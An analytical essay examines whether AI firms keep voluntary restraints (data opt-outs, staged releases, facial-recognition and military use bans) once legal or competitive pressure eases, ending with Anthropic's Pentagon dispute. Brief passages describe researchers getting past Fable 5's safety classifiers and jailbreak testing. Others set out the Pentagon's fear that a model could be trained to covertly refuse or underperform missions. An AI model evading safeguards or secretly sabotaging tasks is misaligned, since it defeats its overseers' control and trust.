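The first appeal ruling went against an AI company. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over the start-up Ross Intelligence, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, to build its own legal search tool. Mills takes the ruling to mean that training isn't fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. Writing for a rights-holders'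 group, Madigan (2026) also thinks the ruling applies well beyond Ross, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. A narrower reading seems safer, because the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" and Ross was building a direct competitor to Westlaw.

In a 1 September filing in the OpenAI litigation, the Justice Department argued for broad fair use and warned that a contrary ruling would help foreign rivals (Sterne Kessler, *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*). Three days later, OpenAI (2026) asked the court to reject both the theory that had worried Chhabria and the argument that authors lose licence fees.

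### Whether companies narrowed their opt-outs afterwards

No public evidence shows that any major AI company narrowed its opt-outs for rights-holders because of the 2025 rulings. OpenAI missed its deadline for Media Manager before those rulings. Its later change to the rules for ChatGPT-User left its promise about training in place.

Microsoft comes closest to an exception. Site owners have been able to opt out of its AI training with NoArchive and NoCache, page tags that originally asked search engines not to show stored copies. These opt-outs will stop working on 1 March 2027 unless sites switch to a new signal, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Owners who switch may get a more useful opt-out, but anyone who set the tags years ago and misses the announcement will lose a protection they had already asked for.

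Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* proposes using ordinary robots.txt rules with one change. The line that normally names a bot instead names a purpose, such as AI training, and the lines below it list the pages the site owner wants to withhold. One entry then covers every participating company, so owners no longer have to keep up with a growing list of crawlers. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their support for the signal on 30 October 2026.

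The signal has large gaps. Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that it has no official status as an internet standard, and that the companies have only committed to supporting it by 2027. It also has no setting for search or for other uses of a page after training, which publishers increasingly worry about. According to Rijo, Google plans to apply it to grounding in Gemini as well as to training, so the same entry may have different effects at different companies.

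These companies expanded an opt-out more than a year after two judges had ruled in favour of AI developers. They did so while the legal threat remained, so the expansion doesn't establish that the practice would survive without it. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, an appeal court had ruled against Ross a month earlier, and OpenAI was still in court. OpenAI published a post defending fair use on the same day that it backed the signal. A company that wants judges and legislators to permit training without a licence has good reason to show that owners can refuse. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators, had predicted to TechCrunch that most creators would never hear of Media Manager, but that it would help to defend training on their work.

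AI developers will lose more training data by honouring the signal if more site owners adopt it. Opt-outs removed half of the tokens in Google's 2024 document, even though owners had to find and set Google's own opt-out. If a large hosting company switched the new signal on for all its customers, AI developers would have to decide whether to honour it, as advertisers did when Microsoft turned on Do Not Track by default.

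### What users can refuse

A chatbot company can change the terms of service its users have accepted. Until August 2025 Anthropic generally didn't train on conversations with its consumer chatbot unless the user had sent feedback or its safety systems had flagged the exchange. On 28 August it announced that it would train on new and resumed chats and coding sessions unless users declined. The permission switch was on by default. Anthropic first gave existing users until 28 September to decide, then extended the deadline to 8 October. It would keep data for up to five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they declined.

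Anthropic now protected only users who opted out, where it had previously protected everyone by default. The change came two months after *Bartz*, but that case was about books, so it is unlikely to be the cause, and no other legal event explains the change well. Competition is a more plausible cause. OpenAI already trained on ordinary users' chats unless they changed a setting, which gave it a kind of data that Anthropic was not using. Anthropic said the data would improve its models and safety systems.

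Business customers kept the stronger protection. Anthropic exempted its commercial services from the change, and OpenAI promised in 2024 not to train on business customers' data. Companies with trade secrets would probably leave an AI provider that started training on their files. People using free chatbots have much less bargaining power, and both companies gave them a weaker promise.

In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after a request from its Irish privacy regulator. It went ahead in May 2025, after notifying users and giving them a form for objecting. European privacy law gives people a right to object when a company relies on its own "legitimate interests" to process their personal data, as Meta did. Americans have no such federal right, and Meta gave them no equivalent way to keep their public posts out of training.

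LinkedIn treated American and European users more alike. In September 2024 American users discovered a setting, on by default, that let the company train AI on their data. LinkedIn had introduced it before updating its privacy policy. The company left out users in the European Economic Area at first, then included them from 3 November 2025, with advance notice and the same setting, also on by default. In both places, opting out stops future training but doesn't undo past training.

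European law therefore seems to have determined whether Meta let users refuse at all, while at LinkedIn it mainly affected timing and notice. The two companies differ in other ways, and neither case shows what happens when a law disappears. But judging by how Meta treats users who lack the European right, its objection form would be at much greater risk if Europe repealed that right than LinkedIn's switch, which LinkedIn gave Americans although no federal law required it.

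## Holding back a model after rivals release one like it

Unlike a data opt-out, which users expect to last, a delay in releasing a model is usually meant to end, so its end doesn't prove that the company has abandoned caution. The company may have found the danger manageable, or a competitor's release may have put it under too much commercial pressure to keep waiting. Several of the cases below have evidence for both explanations.

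### What a staged release is for

According to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a staged release widens access in steps, and the developer is supposed to use the time between steps to reduce risk, for example by watching for malicious users and studying possible harms. A company that withholds a model permanently has no plan to widen access. Ordinary product testing also starts with few users, but its purpose is to find faults or cope with a shortage of computing power.

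A company can limit a model at launch both because it lacks capacity and for safety. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks because it expected more demand than it could serve. It also filtered questions about hacking for safety reasons.

The argument for a staged release has three premises: the model could do serious harm if misused, a delay gives other people time to prepare, and nobody else will offer the same capability in the meantime. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reports that OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in the hope of gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt.

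A rival's release makes the rest of a delay less protective but doesn't undo the protection already provided. Suppose a company plans to wait six months, and after two months a rival releases a model that three-quarters of the likely misusers can use instead. Each of the last four months then protects the public about a quarter as well as each of the first two, so the whole delay provides the equivalent of about 2 + 4 × 0.25 = 3 months of full protection.

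A rival's release also provides evidence of how dangerous such models are. If it causes little visible harm, the company that waited learns that its own model is probably safer than it feared. The rival's release can therefore give the company a legitimate reason to stop waiting while also adding competitive pressure to do so, and we can't tell from the timing of the company's own release which of the two motivated it.

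### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes how the company published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

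By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his replica but decided against it after talking with OpenAI's staff. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University put a 1.5-billion-parameter replica online. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and argued that withholding a model so cheap to copy would not stop anyone determined to misuse it.

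OpenAI waited another 75 days. In its November announcement, it acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its original plan to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It said it was publishing because it had found minimal evidence of misuse, seen beneficial uses, and learned from its research partners.

Some evidence supports the view that OpenAI had learned the risk was manageable. In a study by its partners at Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seems to have added little risk. The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence, because it covers smaller models and a short period, and well-written fake text is hard to spot.

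OpenAI continued its staged release of GPT-2 for more than two months after a public replica appeared. The case is weak evidence of how a developer would act under commercial pressure, since OpenAI wasn't selling the model and lost no customers by waiting.

### Images, chatbots and cloned voices

OpenAI had a product to sell when it showed its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. It admitted users from a waitlist, and on 20 July it began inviting a million more people and charging for heavy use. On 22 August Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, a comparable generator that anyone could download and run. Stability had also planned to release its model in stages, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after Stability first gave people hosted access. OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waitlist on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's public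 release.

OpenAI said it ended the DALL-E 2 waitlist because it had learned from real use and had built stronger filters against sexual and violent images and better ways to detect misuse. That explanation is plausible. Access had been growing quickly before Stable Diffusion appeared, more than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E 2 by the time the waitlist ended, and it would probably have ended within months anyway. Stable Diffusion may well have brought the date forward. But OpenAI kept its filters, even though users of Stable Diffusion could switch theirs off. If OpenAI had simply been matching its rival, it would have had reason to loosen its filters too.

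Google's retreat from caution looks more like a response to competition. In 2020 it declined to offer a public demonstration of its chatbot Meena, citing safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but did not let the public try it until August 2022, and then only in narrow demonstrations. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting in December, Google's leaders defended their slower pace by saying that a wrong answer would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. It opened Bard to a waitlist in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, then dropped the waitlist and opened it to most of the world in May.

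There is little sign that Google had solved the problem it had worried about. Bard made a factual error about a space telescope in its first advertisement. In April, Bloomberg reported that the head of Google's AI governance team had overruled a staff assessment that Bard wasn't ready. Google said senior executives had reviewed the risks and approved a limited, experimental launch. Google still called Bard an experiment and started with a waitlist, but these precautions were much weaker than keeping the chatbot private.

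Millions of people happily used ChatGPT even though it made things up, so Google could have learned that releasing a similar chatbot would probably damage its reputation less than its executives had assumed. That is a legitimate reason to reconsider a commercial risk, but it has no bearing on whether false answers harm the people who believe them.

OpenAI's Voice Engine is the opposite case, because rivals had released similar tools before OpenAI decided to hold back. Voice Engine imitates a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI described it publicly in March 2024 but gave it only to a small group of partners. By then, the start-up ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning for more than a year. In January 2024, a political consultant had also used a cloned voice to imitate President Biden in calls to New Hampshire voters. A year after OpenAI's announcement, TechCrunch found that Voice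 Engine was still in limited preview. OpenAI's developer documentation later offered custom voices to approved business customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker's consent.

OpenAI began withholding Voice Engine when substitutes were already on the market, so a substitute alone is not enough to end a restraint. OpenAI may have acted out of principle, but it also gave up little. It already sold preset voices made with the same technology, so it lost only the riskiest part of the business, and a scandal over a faked politician would have harmed it more than a small company. OpenAI also set no date for deciding on a wider release. A staged release with no date and no published test for moving to the next stage can become permanent without anyone deciding that the model should be withheld for good.

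### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, but didn't release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. This programme, also called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

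Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. The announcement did not specify how strong those safeguards had to be. Anthropic's safety framework did not specify this either, because it had not required Anthropic to restrict the model's release.

Anthropic also decided who could use the model. Organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed a neutral board to make such choices, partly because outside auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over some of this work.

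Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* reports that the partners used the time to look for flaws in their own software, and had found more than ten thousand serious ones by 22 May. Repairs went more slowly. Of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of open-source projects, 75 (14%) had patches, and some maintainers asked for fewer reports because they couldn't keep up. Many of the reports were recent, so the 14% understates the share that maintainers would eventually fix. Even so, two months seems short for this kind of preparation.

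Meanwhile OpenAI was releasing models too.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Gives Mythos Preview to selected partners | |
| 14 April | | Gives GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| 23–24 April | | Releases GPT-5.5 to paying users, then to developers |
| 7 May | | Gives GPT-5.5-Cyber to a limited group of defenders |
| 2 June | Extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations | |
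| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to partners | |

### How close a substitute GPT-5.5 was

The best independent comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a late version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. In 3 of 10 attempts, Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Both models did so well on shorter hacking tasks that those tasks were of little use for comparing them. Overall, GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on some measures but was clearly behind on the hardest one.

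The public didn't get GPT-5.5's full cyber ability, though. OpenAI released the model with filters that it admitted some users might find annoying, and offered fuller access only to people who proved they were defenders. In one example from *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary version refuses to write code that exploits a published flaw, while the version for verified defenders writes it. An attacker who wanted to use GPT-5.5 for what Mythos Preview could do would have had to get past the filters first. OpenAI had started this vetting programme in February, two months before Glasswing, so it wasn't copying Anthropic.

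The two companies disagreed about whether such filters were good enough. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published nine days before GPT-5.5, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for broad release of its current models and expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for stronger ones. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview. It held its position for 47 days after GPT-5.5 came out, which seems inconsistent with the idea that a rival's release ends a restraint almost automatically.

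### Whether Fable 5 ended the restriction

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request. If one detects hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, a change it acknowledged hurt its relationship with customers.

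For the general public, Anthropic replaced a limit on who could use the model with a limit on what they could use it for. The new limit addresses the same danger, and it is a much closer substitute than the risk reports that replaced Anthropic's old pause promise. But it is easier to defeat, because a user who gets around the classifiers has access to a model that was previously available only to vetted organisations.

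Anthropic explained that it had met its own condition. A public contest with more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Outside testing firms hadn't found one either, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number working on these safeguards. This is better evidence of learning than Google could offer for Bard.

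The timing is awkward, however. In late May Anthropic had said it would soon release Mythos-class models to all customers (9to5Mac, 2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company and every other developer "have yet to develop" the necessary safeguards. Seven days later Anthropic called them "robust enough for a general release". The last tests may have finished that week, or the 2 June announcement may have used wording written earlier. Anthropic may also have accepted a lower standard than it had in mind in April. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell. If Anthropic had announced in April how many hours of expert attack the safeguards needed to withstand, anyone could have checked in June whether it had kept to that.

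Competition probably affected when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release the model safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards", and it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, so it gave up income every month it waited. But Anthropic wasn't trying to catch up. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google's models on every benchmark Anthropic compared.

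The form of the release also suggests how the company reconciled the two pressures. Most customers wanted the model for programming and office work, and GPT-5.5 competed for those customers. The dangers were mainly in hacking and biology. Classifiers let Anthropic sell the abilities customers wanted and withhold most of the ones it feared. OpenAI couldn't rely on such safeguards for GPT-2 in 2019, because people who download a model can remove them, and the developer can't recall the model.

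On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic made a version of the substitute argument. It argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already in use, and that GPT-5.5 and others could do what the reported technique had made Fable 5 do.

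Anthropic tested this claim itself and reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had a strong interest in getting its product back, but a government testing centre also judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Access returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce. The suspension is not evidence about voluntary restraint, because the law required it.

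### The versions that stayed restricted

Anthropic has kept the less filtered versions of its models from the general public. It released Fable 5.1 to everyone by 1 September but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). It did the same with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model underneath, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The number of organisations with access grew from about 50 in April to about 200 in June. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

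Anthropic has kept its restrictions, but they haven't yet faced much competitive pressure. OpenAI also reserves its most permissive hacking models for vetted users, so Anthropic loses few customers by doing the same. The government gives Anthropic another reason to keep them. Anthropic needed official approval to restore Mythos 5 to American organisations in June, and has since consulted officials about expanding access. The restricted models also bring in revenue from customers who value being given access.

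A harder test would come if a rival published a model with similar hacking ability and no effective safeguards. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic forecast that many more models of this class would arrive in 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that their developers could release them without effective safeguards. If that happened, vetting defenders would protect the public less, and Anthropic would have a much stronger argument for giving every defender the unfiltered version.

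## Refusing certain uses and customers

Anthropic vets the organisations that use its Mythos models, but it keeps adding more and plans to widen access. A use restriction, such as a refusal to sell to police departments or a ban on designing weapons, has no such planned expansion and stays in force until somebody at the company changes it.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a customer has broken a use restriction. Police forces and armies run the product on their own systems and keep much of what they do with it secret. Even the contracts can be hard to get. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue for the agreements Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, and that many of the documents it obtained were heavily redacted. The seller may not know much more than the public. The U.S.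 District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's limits on military use as purely contractual. The company could not enforce them by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model.

A use restriction also costs the company revenue for as long as it lasts, so a company that adopted one only to head off regulation should drop it soon after the threat fades. The lost revenue grows with the market. Refusing police forces while few of them are buying costs far less than refusing an army that has started signing contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

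### Facial recognition after June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Civil rights groups already distrusted facial recognition. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs, including IBM's and Microsoft's, made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Between 8 and 11 June 2020, three large technology companies announced limits on selling facial recognition.

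| Company | Decision in June 2020 | When it would end | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition | No end date | Took on a face-matching project for the British government |
| Amazon | Stopped police from using its facial recognition | After one year | Extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | Refused to sell the technology to US police departments | When Congress passed a law to govern it | Kept the refusal and added a similar rule for another product in 2024 |

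Amazon hoped its one-year pause would give Congress time to write rules. Congress passed none, and Amazon extended the pause "until further notice" shortly before it was due to end. Microsoft set no expiry date, but its condition left Congress to decide how long the refusal lasted. The condition also suited Microsoft because the company wanted a law. It had supported a bill in Washington State that became law that March and let the police use facial recognition under certain conditions.

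By 2022 the pressure on police to give up facial recognition had weakened. Virginia replaced a near-ban on its use by local police with rules that allowed it, and New Orleans partly lifted its ban. Amazon and Microsoft did not loosen their own restrictions on police use. In 2024 Microsoft also barred American police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

The refusals probably cost the three companies little. Amazon had few known police customers, and CNBC reported in 2020 that facial recognition brought IBM no significant revenue. Police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI and NEC, which made the refusals less useful to the public but no more expensive for the companies. A company that sells mainly to shoppers and offices had little reason to restart a small business that would revive the protests. The cases are therefore better evidence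 of how companies protect their reputations than of whether they would keep a commitment that lost them substantial revenue.

Amazon's pause also covers less than many people assumed. The 2020 announcement applied to "police use" and did not specify whether that included federal agencies. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, to find material such as weapons and nudity in images and video. Amazon replied that the pause was still in force and covered face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations, and that nothing in the disclosure showed a breach. Amazon may well be right, because Rekognition can identify objects without comparing faces. But outsiders can't check which features the FBI uses, and Amazon's definition does not clearly cover federal agencies.

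IBM's 2020 promise to stop selling facial recognition applied to "general-purpose" products. In August 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office to build a system that would match fingerprints and photographs for police and immigration officers. IBM replied that the system could not process video, so nobody could use it to pick faces out of a crowd, and that the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment. The wording of the commitment supports IBM, since a custom system for one government isn't a general-purpose product, and IBM had named mass surveillance and racial profiling as the uses it opposed. However, most people who read the news in 2020 would have thought that IBM was leaving the facial recognition business.

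### Meta's glasses

Facebook once used facial recognition to suggest the names of people in its users' photographs. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect biometric data such as face measurements, and lets individuals sue for up to $5,000 per violation. In February 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement between Facebook and its Illinois users. That November the company, newly renamed Meta, announced it would shut down the tagging system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and the lack of clear rules, but did not rule out using facial recognition again.

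The legal threat then grew in some ways and shrank in others. In July 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the same tagging feature. A month later Illinois limited each person to one award, though its courts had previously allowed one for every scan. In October Meta began testing facial recognition again for narrower purposes, such as detecting scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces and helping people regain access to locked accounts.

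Meta was already discussing a more ambitious plan. The New York Times reported in February 2026 on an internal Meta memo from May 2025 about adding facial recognition to its smart glasses, so that wearers could identify people by looking at them. The memo proposed launching during a "dynamic political environment" in which the groups most likely to object would be busy with other concerns. Companies rarely write down that they are timing a decision around a gap in outside pressure. The memo came from one division and doesn't prove that Meta's leaders agreed, but it is much better evidence of motive than most cases in this field offer, where outsiders have to guess from dates.

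On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had put code for the feature, called NameTag, into the glasses' phone app. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that Meta had added core parts as early as January but did not appear to have switched the feature on. Meta called the work "purely exploratory" and said it had made no final decision. The next day it removed the code (Miller, 2026, *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app*), after an outcry led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), published on 22 September, reports no launch since.

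Meta's critics were not too busy to respond. The code lasted one day after it became public, which suggests that Meta is still sensitive to public attention, even if it expects that attention to come and go. But WIRED found the code only by examining the app, five months after Meta started adding it. If Meta had kept the work on its own servers, nobody outside the company would have known about it until launch.

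### Why OpenAI and Google dropped their military bans

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a rule against using its tools to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted broad principles that people could easily remember and apply, and to allow some national security work, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to protect open-source software from hackers.

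The wish for simpler wording can't explain the change, because a ban on military use was already simple. The second reason is more candid, but OpenAI could have made an exception for defensive work if that was all it wanted. By December 2024 it was working with the weapons maker Anduril on systems that defend troops against drones. OpenAI changed the policy because the ban kept it from working with a customer it wanted. No court ruling or election had come just before the change, and no regulator had threatened to ban military AI.

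Google had adopted its ban under pressure from its staff. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used Google's software to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 it replaced the pledge with a general commitment to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on goals including national security.

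President Trump had taken office 15 days earlier, but Google's incentives had been changing for longer. Microsoft and Amazon were selling to the military, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made defence work more respectable in Silicon Valley. Google's staff had also lost influence. When employees held sit-ins in April 2024 over a cloud contract with Israel, Google fired about 50 of them. The new commitment is much weaker than the old pledge, which ruled out weapons contracts even for lawful weapons. Google can now judge each contract by its likely benefits and risks.

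A ban can also fail because the company cannot enforce it. The licence for Meta's Llama models forbade military use, but anyone could download them, so the ban restrained only people who chose to obey it. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence. Reuters learned of the breach only because the researchers had published papers about their work. On 4 November Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. After the Reuters report, Meta would have found it awkward to keep refusing its own government.

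### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

Anthropic had relaxed its rules for the military as well. The Pentagon had used its Claude models since 2024, and by January 2026 the terms permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. The terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but refused to lift those two bans.

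Amodei defended Anthropic's weapons ban by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job and that mistakes could be grave. He also argued that the law had not kept up with surveillance. Agencies can often lawfully obtain scattered records about people, and AI could combine them on a scale that legislators never considered. A limit to "lawful" uses would therefore protect Americans less than it seems to.

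On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Hegseth also declared that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

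Competitors were ready to take the work. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns with him. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to supply its Grok model without restrictions, according to a Lawfare commentary. OpenAI's position was less clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said before the deadline that he shared Anthropic's "red lines" (Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026)). Within about a day of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work and claimed three red lines, against mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

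The Lawfare commentary points out that the wording OpenAI published was looser than its summary. The limit on autonomous weapons applied only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Hegseth can rewrite department policy. The surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which leaves room for monitoring with some constraints. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but the two contracts did differ on the point that had caused the dispute. Anthropic's terms could forbid a lawful use, while OpenAI's weapons limit, as Lawfare quotes it, would lapse if law and policy stopped requiring human control.

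Anthropic's refusal threatened much more revenue than its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. McNamee, citing other outlets in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, reports that defence technology firms began dropping Claude, although the military kept using it in the war with Iran, inside a targeting system built by Palantir.

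### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but it objected to a private company deciding the matter. Congress, the courts and elected officials set the limits on what the military may do. Voters can remove those officials if they dislike the result, but they did not elect Anthropic. If one supplier can add its own limits on top of the law, the next can add different ones, and Anthropic's supporters might hate some of them.

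During an operation, an officer may have to decide quickly whether a task falls under a term such as "mass surveillance" or "autonomous," whose boundaries are unclear. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see this as giving a supplier a veto. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

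Another worry is that nobody fully understands how a language model will behave, so a manufacturer who disapproved of certain missions could train the model to refuse them or do them badly, and the buyer might not find out until a mission failed. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal.

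These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. Anthropic did not dispute its right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier. They are much weaker reasons for banning contractors' civilian dealings with Anthropic. The government conceded in court that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model of its kind, and any developer could train hidden refusals into a model. Anthropic stood out because it had stated its objections openly, and a company planning sabotage would have had more reason to sign the contract quietly.

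### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it could not reach, change or switch off a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Lin also found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "we are very close here".

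The appeals court in Washington disagreed, and in April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

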